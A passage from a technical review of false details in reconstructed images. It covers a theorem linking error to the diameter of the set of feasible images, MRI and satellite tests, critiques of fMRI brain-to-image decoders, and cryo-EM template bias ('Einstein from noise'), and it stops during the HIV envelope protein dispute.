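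If a consistent method adds a false detail d to the true image x, the noise-free measurements of x and x + d both lie within ε of the actual measurement, so they lie within 2ε of each other. A consistent method can therefore add only details that change the noise-free measurement by at most 2ε.

The diameter, D, limits the size of the detail in the image itself. If the method returns only realistic, consistent images, its result and the true image are both in the feasible set, so they are at most D apart. The two feasible images that are furthest apart differ by D, so any single image the method returns must be at least D/2 away from one of them. If that one is the true image, the result contains a false detail, or lacks a real one, of at least that size.

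Iagaru and colleagues state this as a theorem about hallucinations of size η, which they define as results within η of a realistic false image and at least η from the true one. For every η below D/2, a consistent method with realistic results hallucinates at that size on at least one feasible image. The same holds for a method that returns several images, as long as they are all within η of each other. Some reconstructions may still be free of such errors, because the method may happen to return the true image.

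A second version of the theorem assumes stability instead of consistency. If noise changes the result by no more than η, the method again hallucinates on some feasible image. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training, a common way to make networks stable, does not protect against false details.

In the two-component example, suppose that x and x + d are the only realistic images. Their readings are 0.01 apart. If the noise can reach 0.006, the reading (1, 0.005) could have come from either image, and the diameter is 1. Any value a method returns for the second component will then be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two images. If the noise stays below 0.004, no reading fits both images.

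Returning exactly 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case error, but the result is unrealistic because no real object in this example has that value. Similarly, an average of several sharp pictures is usually a blur. The half-diameter limit on the error also applies to this method, although the method would not count as hallucinating.

### Estimating the diameter from a dataset

Nobody has a complete list of realistic images, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a dataset of examples. For a given measurement, their algorithm works as follows:

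1. Apply the forward model to every example and keep those whose noise-free measurement is within ε of the given one.
2. Compute the distance between every two of the remaining examples.
3. Take the largest of these distances.

If the examples are realistic, the estimate can be too small but never too large. Every pair the algorithm finds is a pair of feasible images, but the two most distant feasible images may be missing from the dataset. For example, if the largest distance found is 6 and the true diameter is 10, the algorithm shows that an error of at least 3 is possible, when the correct figure is 5. The lower limit of 3 is still valid, but a false detail could be larger than 6.

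Adding examples never lowers the estimate. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it converges to the true diameter as the number of examples grows, if the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives some probability to every part of the collection of realistic images. A dataset without any rare tumours does not meet this condition, however large it is. If no examples match the measurement, the method is inconclusive. A single match gives an estimate of zero, which doesn't guarantee safety.

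### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

The digits experiment tested whether more ambiguity leads to more false details. Iagaru and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three networks to restore them, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. For comparison, the most similar pairs of shrunken digits in the dataset were 0.2 to 0.4 apart. The researchers left all 1s, 3s and 4s out of the training data and inspected the results for 100 test images.

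The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, even on digits missing from its training set. The network trained at a noise level of 0.3 produced some, and the one trained at 0.6 produced more and worse ones. The same digits were missing from all three training sets, so noise accounts for the difference. The experiment doesn't show how many errors the noisy networks would have made if they had been trained on every digit.

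With zero noise, the estimated diameters were zero because no two digits in the dataset have identical shrunken versions. This is partly because the dataset is finite. The shrunken image has only 144 values for 784 unknown pixels, so one could change a digit slightly without affecting its measurement or making it look less realistic.

In one error at the highest noise level, a 4 was reconstructed as a 9. The researchers shrank the false 9, made 50 copies with different noise and reconstructed each one. All 50 reconstructions were closer to the 9 than to the 4. Where the two digits differ, the average brightness difference per pixel was at most 0.70 from the 9 and at least 0.90 from the 4. A correctly restored 7 also met the formal definition of a hallucination, but only for sizes between 0.17 and 0.37. The definition therefore needs a threshold, which experts have to choose for each application.

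#### Details that an MRI scan misses

For MRI, the researchers used more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of scans, and simulated a scan eight times faster than a full one. Their search of the dataset found no natural pairs to compare, because even the two most similar measurements differed by more than noise could plausibly explain.

Instead, they made pairs by hand. They took a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space component and blended this into another scan, so that the original and altered scans had almost the same measurement. A U-Net, a standard network, returned nearly the same image for both scans when they added or removed blood vessels, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) or added a pineal cyst. If the patient had really had the cyst, the network would have missed it.

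A larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, gave a different result. Much of it affected the measurement, and its null-space component no longer looked like the original. A consistent method could therefore neither invent nor hide the mass in its original form. The simulation combined the signals of several receiver coils into one, whereas a real scanner can use the differences between coils as extra information. A clinical scan may therefore miss less than the simulation suggests.

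To compare errors with the theoretical limit, the researchers replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 of them. The worst error was usually larger than half the estimated diameter but of the same order of magnitude. Some errors exceeded the whole estimated diameter, which is consistent with the theory because each estimate used only two images and the true diameter could be much larger. The researchers excluded some scans because the network had returned very different images for the two versions, so the sample leaves out some cases in which the network could tell them apart.

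#### Farmland in a forest

The search worked better on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, where the task was to sharpen them from 10 metres to 2.5 metres per pixel. Iagaru and colleagues split the dataset of only 179 image pairs into more than 160,000 patches, each 40 metres wide, and found many that looked the same at low resolution but had different content. For some patches in the middle of a forest, farmland also fitted the low-resolution image.

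By pasting in details by hand, the researchers found that the low-resolution image could not show whether certain buildings were in good condition, but did show that a group of houses was there. When they tried to remove the houses without changing the measurement, the houses only became blurred.

The errors of a diffusion model on these patches were close to half the estimated diameter, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. The researchers take this to mean that the model predicted values near the middle of the feasible set and avoided sharp detail. But the analysis treats each patch separately. A field inside a forest is possible but unlikely, and a method that uses the surrounding pixels can account for this. The diameters for separate patches may therefore overstate the uncertainty about a whole image.

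### New artefacts in clinical MRI

These experiments used simulated measurements. For evidence from hospitals, Iagaru and colleagues quote a study by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues in the American Journal of Neuroradiology, which evaluated Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens Healthineers software that uses deep learning to reconstruct MRI scans. The software allows the scanner to record less data, so scans can be shorter. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, for example, one type of scan took 2 minutes 37 seconds with the software and 3 minutes 51 seconds without it.

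Hakim and colleagues compared the faster scans with standard ones. The unit in most of their figures is the sequence, a series of images taken with one set of scanner settings.

| Finding for the faster scans | Share |
|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality better than or equal to the standard scan | 95.7% of sequences |
| Existing artefacts more pronounced | 27.3% of sequences |
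| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

Of the faster sequences, 84.8% had artefacts that were absent from the standard version. This figure is not the share of patients who were misdiagnosed or the share of sequences with a false lesion. The new artefacts were common in the brainstem and deep grey matter. The faster scans also showed the boundaries of some structures less clearly, including the hippocampus and cerebellum.

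In two patients, the faster scans had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but they contained new bright or dark areas in the temporal lobes that a doctor could have mistaken for disease. Neither patient had a lesion there. The faster scans could therefore receive high quality ratings despite their high rate of new artefacts, because a false detail does not necessarily make an image look worse.

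Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The figures don't quite establish this, because an artefact need not be a detail that the network has learned from other images. Song and Kim (2025), in *Research strategy for improving aliasing artifacts caused by DRB (Deep Resolve Boost)*, tried to reduce aliasing in scans of the lower spine by changing the scanner settings or adding a receiver coil. In aliasing, parts of the body appear in the wrong place because the scanner has recorded too little data.

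The comparison of faster scans with standard ones also combines two changes, less recorded data and a different reconstruction method. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* separates them for breast MRI by reconstructing the same raw data with and without deep learning (Deep Resolve Boost together with a companion program). The deep-learning images had a better signal-to-noise ratio, and their structures were easier to see. However, false structures can also be highly visible, so these measures don't establish that the structures are real.

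### Several answers or more measurements

The diameter of the feasible set counts every realistic image equally, however rare. A cyst found in one patient in a thousand can widen the set as much as one found in half of all patients. A Bayesian posterior weights images by how likely they are, so the typical error of a good method may be far smaller than half the diameter. For a patient who has the rare cyst, however, the worst-case error is the relevant one.

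A method can avoid the half-diameter theorem by returning several images that differ from each other by more than the detail in question. In one of the satellite tests, Iagaru and colleagues generated 11 reconstructions with the diffusion model. The full set varied too much to meet the conditions for a systematic hallucination, so they had to select 7 of the images. A user who sees all 11 has a better chance of noticing that the detail is uncertain. However, each image can still contain false details, and a prior with a narrow training set may produce the same error in all 11. The variation is informative only if it covers the realistic alternatives.

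More or better measurements can narrow the set of images consistent with the data, but they can show whether a particular detail is real only if they are sensitive to it. For the two patients with suspicious areas in their temporal lobes, other sequences from the same examination, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions.

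## Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Engineers know how a hospital scanner produces its signal, so software can check whether a reconstructed image would have produced the recorded signal. Researchers who reconstruct what a person was looking at from brain activity have no such exact model. Most of their methods learn from examples how to turn activity into a picture. These examples are scarce because someone has to lie in a scanner and look at each picture. The recordings are also noisy, and the image generators that complete the picture are very powerful, so the training images can easily influence the result more than the brain activity does.

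### From brain activity to a picture

The recordings come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each recording is a list of values, one per voxel (a small block of brain tissue). The most popular dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), contains recordings of eight people looking at photographs from COCO, a public dataset of captioned everyday scenes. Reconstruction methods typically use about 14,000 voxels from a person's visual areas.

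The usual method has two parts, a translator and a generator. The translator turns voxel values into image features, which are numbers a neural network computes to describe a picture. A common choice of network is CLIP, which is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar codes. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI* explains that a CLIP code cannot be converted directly back into pixels, but can steer a generator towards the right category. Many translators therefore also predict features that describe the rough layout. The generator makes a blurry picture from the layout features, and a diffusion model redraws it, guided by the CLIP features.

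The translator is often a ridge regression, which predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the voxel values and penalises large weights, much as the method in the first section penalises large image values. Only the translator is trained on brain recordings. The diffusion model has already been trained on a huge collection of images, so it can generate a convincing giraffe even if the brain recording supplied only the category.

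### Two methods and a second dataset

StableDiffusionReconstruction (Takagi and Nishimoto, 2023) and Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) both produced realistic pictures from NSD recordings. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also work on unfamiliar images. They used iCNN for comparison, a 2019 method that adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from brain activity. These features come from the intermediate layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network.

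The critics had a stake in this comparison. Yukiyasu Kamitani, the critique's senior author, had helped develop iCNN, and his group had collected the second dataset, Deeprecon, for iCNN.

On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the test images. StableDiffusionReconstruction also captured the content, though slightly less well than in the original paper. Deeprecon is harder because its test photographs show categories absent from the training photographs, and some of its test images are simple geometric shapes. Both methods still produced realistic pictures on Deeprecon, even for the shapes, but the pictures were much less like the images the person had seen. iCNN preserved the main structures on both datasets.

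This comparison relied on visual inspection of results from one person per dataset. Deeprecon also has only about 8,000 recordings per person, compared with 30,000 in NSD, which may explain part of the drop. iCNN's results show that the smaller dataset contained usable information, but its developers had designed it using that dataset. Tests within NSD provide better evidence because the researchers could hold the amount of data constant.

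### Forty clusters

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP text features of the NSD images with UMAP, a technique that arranges similar items close together on a flat map. The images formed about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each one. The test images fell into the same clusters as the training images. For the test images that the researchers show, the closest training images were also similar in layout. COCO labels 80 categories of object, so the 40 clusters are not a count of everything in the photographs. How sharply UMAP separates clusters also depends on its settings, but the default settings gave a similar structure.

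The researchers then tested the translator without the generator. For each test image, they compared the predicted features with the true features of that image and of all 8,859 training images. The predicted CLIP features were almost never closest to those of the test image, while predicted VGG19 features from intermediate layers did moderately well. The test is demanding because a prediction that correctly describes a giraffe in a field can easily be closer to one of the many training images of giraffes than to the test image. The predicted CLIP features may therefore still have contained some information about the image the person had seen, but seldom enough to single it out.

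In another test, the researchers left a whole cluster out of training, then predicted the features of images from that cluster and compared each prediction with the average features of all 40 clusters. Identification accuracy often fell to 0%, below the 2.5% expected from random guessing, because the predictions moved into the clusters used in training. A control translator trained on the same number of images from all 40 clusters did far better.

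Pairwise identification, a common score in this field, hardly revealed the failure. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the true image than to one other test image, so guessing gives 50%. Scores for the left-out clusters often stayed above 50%. For example, if a skiing photograph leads to a prediction close to snowboarding, the prediction is wrong but still closer to skiing than to a giraffe.

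Shirakawa and colleagues also calculated how high this score can be when a method recognises only categories. Suppose that the test images fall equally into k categories. The method guesses when both candidates belong to the same category and is right with probability q when they don't. Its expected score is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two categories and q = 1, this gives 75%. With 40 categories, it gives 98.75%, even though the method can't distinguish one giraffe photograph from another.

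### A match from shuffled data

For each test image, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures and presented the one most similar to the image the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with a negative control, an input known to lack information about the image. They shuffled each voxel's values separately across the test recordings, so every voxel kept its usual range but the combined pattern no longer corresponded to any image.

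The first test used shuffled data for the layout features and real data for the text features. The second used shuffled data for both. In both tests, choosing the best of five images produced some convincing matches. The information about the target came from this selection step, which used the true image.

The examples don't show how often this happens. If each output landed at random in one of 40 equally common clusters, five attempts would include the right cluster for about 12% of the test images. Those images would be enough to fill a figure with good matches, even though most test images would have none.

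Brain-Diffuser did not select pictures in this way, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. Takagi and Nishimoto changed their procedure in a later report, where they generated five pictures and showed three chosen at random. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on imagined pictures, proposes that researchers fix the number of samples and the selection rule before evaluation.

The generator can also limit how closely the output matches the original, even with a perfect translator. When Shirakawa and colleagues supplied the true features, both diffusion methods returned pictures with similar content but a different appearance. In Brain-Diffuser, the layout features alone gave a close copy, while the pictures generated from CLIP features differed greatly from the originals. iCNN closely recovered the originals, partly because it uses features from VGG19, whose intermediate layers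 retain much of the picture. Adjusting pixels to match these features recovered reasonable images from around the 11th of the network's 19 layers, and from as far as the 15th with a trained generator.

### Why the translator stays among its training images

The left-out clusters can be explained partly by the algebra of ridge regression. Let each row of B be one training recording and each row of V the features of the corresponding picture. With a penalty of strength λ, the regression weights are

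W = (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹BᵀV

For a new recording b, the predicted features are Wᵀb. Substituting W gives

prediction = Vᵀm = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ... + mₙvₙ

where m = B(BᵀB + λI)⁻¹b, and v₁ to vₙ are the features of the n training pictures. The new recording affects only the weights in m. The prediction is always a weighted sum of training features, so it cannot leave their span, which is the set of all such sums. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement output dimension collapse.

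Suppose there are three features and two training pictures, with the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third value in every prediction is then zero. If the new picture's features are (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0, 0), whatever the brain recording contains. The third feature resembles a null-space component because no measurement can change its predicted value. But here the limit comes from the training pictures, and the brain recording may well contain the missing information.

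With thousands of training pictures, the span can have thousands of dimensions, so the strict limit may still allow a wide range of outputs. In practice, clustering narrows that range. If the training pictures differ mainly in which of a few clusters they belong to, the regression mostly learns to move between those clusters.

#### What more variety does

Shirakawa and colleagues used simulations to test how the variety of training data affects reconstruction. They generated clustered features, derived artificial brain recordings from them and trained a ridge regression. With few training clusters, the regression never identified a cluster absent from its training data. As the number of training clusters grew, it came to identify new clusters as well as familiar ones. The amount of training data stayed the same, so the improvement came from the greater variety of clusters.

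The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. The training set only has to cover every direction in the feature space, because the regression can then combine directions to reach points it wasn't trained on. Filling the whole space would take exponentially many clusters. However, the simulations favour this solution because the artificial recordings depended linearly on the features, which may not be true of real brain activity.

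#### A diagnostic and a partial remedy

Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) show in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* that the problem can also arise without clusters. Their VGG19 features have about a million dimensions, but Deeprecon has 1,200 training pictures, so the training features span at most 0.12% of the dimensions.

One diagnostic needs no brain data. It projects a test picture's true features onto the span of the training features, which gives the best prediction a ridge regression could make. The distance between this projection and the true features is an error that no brain recording can remove. The squared error of an actual prediction is the square of this distance plus the squared error within the span.

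On Deeprecon, the unavoidable error averaged 70% of the total for natural photographs from new categories and 40% for geometric shapes. Pictures generated from the best possible prediction were about as blurred as those generated from actual brain data. The unavoidable error remained large even when the training and test categories overlapped, so new categories alone don't explain it. To isolate the effect, Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's usual translator with ridge regression in the main test. They found similar results with Brain-Diffuser.

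Their remedy is sparse regression, which chooses a separate set of voxels for each feature. Each feature then has its own weights m, so the prediction is no longer one weighted sum of whole training pictures. Suppose two training pictures have the features (1, 1) and (2, 2). With shared weights, the two predicted features are always equal, but with separate weights the prediction can be (1, 2). A feature that is zero in every training picture is still predicted as zero, so the remedy allows new combinations of features but not features absent from the training set.

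In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues trained separate decoders for local parts of the visual field, using 400 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of this kind, and by combining the decoders they could reconstruct new ones, including crosses and letters.

How much sparse regression helps depends heavily on noise. The theory of Otsuka and colleagues gives the expected error when the signal has a variance of 1. Suppose there are a fifth as many training samples as voxels or features, and sparse regression keeps a tenth of the voxels, including all the relevant ones. With a noise level of 0.1, the error falls from 0.81 for ridge regression to 0.02 for sparse regression. With a noise level of 5, which the researchers consider a reasonable reference for fMRI, it falls only from 25.99 to 25.93.

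On real data, sparse regression reduced the error modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. The researchers expect further progress to require less measurement noise.

### How much brain signal a method uses

In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) at MIT and Google DeepMind measured how much brain signal a method needs to achieve its usual scores. They inserted a bottleneck that compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, then trained the translator to predict the image features from that list alone. They varied the length of the list to see how quickly the scores approached those of the full method.

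Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxel values, but 50 numbers were enough to achieve most of its performance. The researchers also measured a performance floor by training and running the method on random numbers instead of brain recordings, and a ceiling by giving the generator the true image features.

| Measure of similarity | Floor | Ceiling | Share of the full method's score with 50 numbers |
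|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (perceptual similarity) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Without any brain signal, the method still reaches half of the highest possible SSIM and more than half of the highest possible CLIP similarity, so the generator accounts for part of the high shares on those two measures. Pixel correlation is close to zero without a brain signal, so its 89% is more informative. However, a quarter of the DreamSim score does depend on a wider channel.

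Fifty numbers can still carry a lot of information. Mayo and colleagues found that the 50 numbers varied in only about 16 independent directions, but even four distinguishable levels in each direction would give more than four billion combinations. The original recordings also contain much redundancy, with about 2,257 effective dimensions. The results therefore show that the method uses only a small part of the recording, not that it ignores the brain.

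A bottleneck of very few numbers was enough to carry information about brightness, contrast and the amount of edge detail, and a larger one hardly improved it. Information about the main object's category kept increasing with the size of the bottleneck. StableDiffusionReconstruction also reached most of its performance with a narrow bottleneck.

Image generators improve independently of brain recordings, so a new method can score better without extracting any more information from the brain. Reporting the floor and the curve for different bottlenecks helps to distinguish gains due to a better generator from gains due to better use of the recordings. The test is laborious because researchers have to retrain each method with the bottleneck in place, and they learn little from it about methods that barely exceed the floor.

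### Pictures that people only imagined

Imagined pictures are harder to reconstruct than seen ones, and there is no image on a screen to compare the result with in detail. In 2024, Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima published a method for reconstructing them that extended iCNN with CLIP features and a form of Bayesian sampling. Nishimoto had co-developed StableDiffusionReconstruction. Majima had worked on iCNN and co-authored the critique described above, so the dispute that followed is partly between past collaborators.

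The developers' *FAQ (English)* reports that their reconstructions identified the imagined picture out of two candidates 75.3% of the time. The older iCNN method scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, argue that this score is circular. The method adjusts a picture until its features match those decoded from the brain, and the evaluation then measures similarity using the same features. To show this, they ran the released code with only the decoded CLIP features and reconstructed ten natural images. The pictures differed substantially from the targets, yet pairwise identification accuracy was still about 75% in CLIP's feature space, compared with close to 50% using pixel correlation.

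The demonstration shows that poor pictures can score about 75%. If the decoded features alone can identify the target, so can any picture with those features, whatever it looks like to a person. The score is then evidence that brain activity contained some information about the imagined subject. Pixel correlation has the opposite weakness, because it would penalise a recognisable leopard in the wrong part of the frame. The demonstration used a reduced version of the published method, so it doesn't show that the full method's pictures score at chance on pixels.

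In the FAQ, the developers say they scored each method with the similarity measure it was built on, to make the comparison fair. This gives both methods the same kind of advantage, and the older method, iCNN, still scored only 50.3%, so circularity doesn't guarantee a high score. But the two percentages come from different measures, which makes them hard to compare. The developers also left out geometric shapes, which are easy to distinguish from natural images. The critics note that human judges identified over 80% of iCNN's imagined pictures in the original study. But the developers say in the FAQ that iCNN worked on imagined shapes such as "X" and "+" and struggled with imagined animals and objects, so the 80% and 50.3% figures don't directly contradict each other.

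Human ratings could have helped settle the matter. The developers prepared some but did not include them. They say that such ratings vary between raters and that none of the five reviewers asked for any. The FAQ is undated and doesn't address the reanalysis.

Shirakawa and colleagues raise two further objections that don't depend on the choice of score. The main figures showed results from only one of the three participants, and the other participants' pictures, in the supplement, looked noticeably worse. The critics also couldn't consistently reproduce pictures as good as the published examples, even after several runs on the same data. Separately, they removed the CLIP features, the Bayesian sampling or both, and found that no version was consistently best on similarity measures that the method had not optimised.

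The sampling step changed the final picture by an average of about 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The method kept only the last sample, so it did not show which details were uncertain. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) disclose in *Phantom Evidence*, a general essay on convincing AI outputs as evidence, that the reanalysis is an unrefereed preprint they co-wrote.

The abstract of *MIRAGE*, a later paper, reports that some decoders trained on seen pictures do quite well on imagined ones while others fail, and that the best decoder for seen pictures is not necessarily the best for imagined ones. *NSD-Imagery* (2025) tested an older decoder, MindEye1, on simple imagined images and reports a pixel correlation of 0.033 and pairwise scores between 37% and 62%, depending on the features used for the comparison.

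MIRAGE, the decoder that followed from this analysis, also generates multiple candidates (16 per recording) and selects the one whose CLIP features are closest to those decoded from the brain. Unlike the best-of-five procedure, this selection doesn't use the true image, so it can't bring in outside information about the answer. Scoring the selected picture with the same CLIP network would still be partly circular.

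### Newer decoders and unfamiliar concepts

Most of the evidence on output dimension collapse comes from Kamitani's laboratory. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested for it independently, using newer decoders, in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They removed every NSD image containing a broad concept, such as animals, from one person's training set, then tested the decoder only on images containing that concept. They repeated this for 12 concepts and four people.

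Kim and colleagues used COCO's object labels, rather than clusters in a feature space, to decide which images to remove, so a photograph with an animal in the background also counts as an animal picture. They then ran an object detector on the reconstructions to measure object recall, the share of cases in which the reconstruction contains the right object, such as a zebra when the original photograph shows a zebra.

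| Decoder | Recall, concept in training | Recall, concept removed | Recall, concept removed but synthetic recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost almost four-fifths of their recall when images containing a concept were removed from the training data. Removing the same number of images without the concept made practically no difference, so the losses weren't simply due to having less data. Brain-IT, published in 2026, kept 63% of its recall, so newer decoders don't all fail to the same degree. It might do better with the synthetic training data that its developers normally use, which Kim and colleagues left out to keep the comparison fair.

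Pairwise scores were again a poor indicator of this failure. When the concept was missing from a person's training recordings, MindEye2's CLIP score fell from 93.0% to 83.5%, while its recall fell from 0.443 to 0.096. MindEye2 and Brain-IT had also trained on other people's recordings that included the concept, but this was not enough to transfer it to a person whose own training set lacked it.

#### Recordings from a learned forward model

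The last column of the table shows the results of a remedy that Kim and colleagues tested. They trained an encoder, a network that predicts a person's brain activity from a picture (in effect, a learned forward model). The encoder was also trained without that person's responses to the missing concept. They used it to generate artificial recordings for the removed pictures and added these to the decoder's training set. This recovered between 37% and 87% of the loss in the recall and high-level similarity scores, depending on the decoder and the score.

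The encoder handles a new concept better because it starts from a picture. Its visual network was trained beforehand on a large image collection and already represents animals well, so the encoder only has to learn how those representations relate to voxels. A decoder works in the other direction and has to learn which patterns of activity correspond to animals, but its training set contains no pictures of animals. For a ridge-regression translator like Brain-Diffuser's, the artificial pairs also widen the span by adding the features of animal pictures to V.

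Several controls support this explanation. For one person, correctly matched artificial recordings recovered 64% of the lost recall. Artificial recordings for other kinds of picture recovered 2%, or 12% when paired with pictures of the missing concept. False appearances of the concept also remained rarer than with a decoder trained on real recordings of it, so the improvement did not come just from drawing the concept more often.

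Most of the benefit remained without other people's recordings of the concept. In a separate comparison, an encoder trained without anyone's responses to the concept recovered 41% of the lost recall, compared with 59% for one trained on other people's responses. The quality of the visual network mattered much more, since the artificial recordings gave almost no benefit when random values replaced its trained ones.

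Real recordings of the concept still worked better than artificial ones. The pictures used to make the artificial recordings must also include the concept, although nobody has to choose them for that reason. If a concept becomes relevant only after training, developers have to retrain or fine-tune the decoder.

Results from other datasets are harder to interpret. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) used THINGS-fMRI, with 720 concepts in the training set and 100 test images, each of a different concept. An existing method, BrainFlora, scored 58% to 62% on three pairwise measures, far below the scores usual on NSD. A new method, MindHier, did better on a measure of distance between image features (0.589 against 0.661, where lower is better). But the scans followed a different procedure from NSD's, so the low scores can't be attributed to unfamiliar pictures alone.

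## How a template appears in averaged noise

The brain decoders relied on generators trained on huge image collections. A single picture can also serve as the prior and determine the result, even without a neural network. The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which biologists use to work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and image them with an electron beam weak enough to limit damage. Each copy appears as a faint shadow at an unknown position and orientation, usually with a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.1. Software finds the copies (called particle picking), aligns them and averages them so that the noise cancels. Both picking and alignment can use a template, a picture of what the researchers expect to find.

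### Aligning noise to a portrait

Nikolaus Grigorieff's group generated 1,000 images of pure noise and used a portrait of Albert Einstein as the template. They shifted and rotated each noise image to match the portrait as closely as possible, then averaged the results. The average showed a blurred Einstein. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) recount the experiment in *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"*.

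Suppose noise images are aligned to a template with two pixels, bright on the left and dark on the right, and the only possible adjustment is to swap an image's pixels. Each image has two independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image matches the template better with its larger value on the left, so the method swaps the pixels whenever the right one is larger. The average of the aligned images approaches 0.56 on the left and −0.56 on the right, and the false pattern becomes clearer as more images are added. Without alignment, both values would approach zero.

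Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests), and the phases largely determine where edges and outlines appear. In *Einstein from Noise*, Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) prove that if the noise is Gaussian and independent in every pixel, the phase of each wave in the average converges to its phase in the template. The mean squared phase error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of noise images. The magnitudes converge to values above zero but need not match the template's, so the average reproduces the template's outlines but may get its contrast wrong. The proof covers shifts but not rotations, and it requires the template to contain every wave, except possibly the constant brightness.

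For very large templates in which no wave dominates, the result is more specific:

mean squared phase error ≈ 1/(4 M |X|² ln d)

Here d is the number of pixels and |X| is the magnitude of the wave in a template scaled so that the squared magnitudes sum to 1. With 16,384 pixels and a wave of average strength, the typical error is about 12 degrees for 10,000 noise images and about 1 degree for a million. In this limit the magnitudes match too, and the average becomes a scaled copy of the template. With other kinds of noise the phases may not converge, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average is still positively correlated with the template.

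Real images contain some signal, which competes with the template. In *Expectation-maximization for multi-reference alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2025), the same researchers made 20,000 noisy, shifted copies of a portrait of Isaac Newton and used an image of Einstein as the starting template. They realigned the copies to the latest average up to 200 times. At extremely low signal-to-noise ratios, the result still looked like Einstein. At a ratio of 0.005, Newton emerged, but after about 50 rounds the picture deteriorated because the noise had also become aligned to Newton. This deterioration resembles the semi-convergence of the Landweber iteration. Using only a small batch of images in each round reduced both problems.

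### Keeping only the best matches

Selecting images can produce the template without any alignment. Suppose researchers have n noise images of p pixels each and average only the m that best match the template. Wang and colleagues show that the correlation between this average and the template is about

√(2c/(1 + 2c)), where c = (m/p) ln(n/m)

A rough argument leads to the same formula. Measured in units of the pixel noise, each selected image contains the template with a strength of about √(2 ln(n/m)), because that is what got it selected. Averaging leaves this part unchanged. The rest of each image is random, with a total squared size of about p, and averaging m images reduces this to p/m. The correlation is the template part divided by the length of the whole average:

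√(2 ln(n/m)) / √(2 ln(n/m) + p/m)

Multiplying the top and bottom by √(m/p) gives the formula.

For example, keeping the best 1,000 of a million noise images of 128 by 128 pixels (p = 16,384) gives c = (1,000/16,384) × ln(1,000) = 0.42 and a correlation of about 0.68. The approximation requires n, p and m to be large, and (ln n)²/p and m/n to be small. Here these last two ratios are 0.012 and 0.001. A refined version of the formula gives 0.64, so the simple one is slightly too high.

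Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation with two million noise images of 120 by 120 pixels and Einstein's face as the template. The table compares their results with the two formulas.

| Images averaged | Simulated correlation | Simple formula | Refined formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The best single image had a correlation of only 0.039 with the template and looked like noise, so a researcher checking the selected images one at a time would see nothing suspicious. Other templates, including a chessboard and a leopard cat, gave similar correlations.

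### The dispute over an HIV protein

Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues published structures of the envelope protein that HIV uses to enter cells. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) described a hollow, cage-like shape at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2013) reported a much finer resolution of 6 Å. Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam each published a critique. The main question was whether the images contained the protein or only noise that resembled the template.

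Mao and Sodroski defended their approach in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs* (Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski, 2013). They used a view of their own HIV structure as a template to pick 4,485 "particles" from simulated noise, and the average closely resembled the template. They then realigned the images with a maximum-likelihood method, which considers every possible alignment of an image and weights each by its probability. The template faded and disappeared, even when they used the biased average as the starting point. Images of frozen buffer without protein gave the same result.

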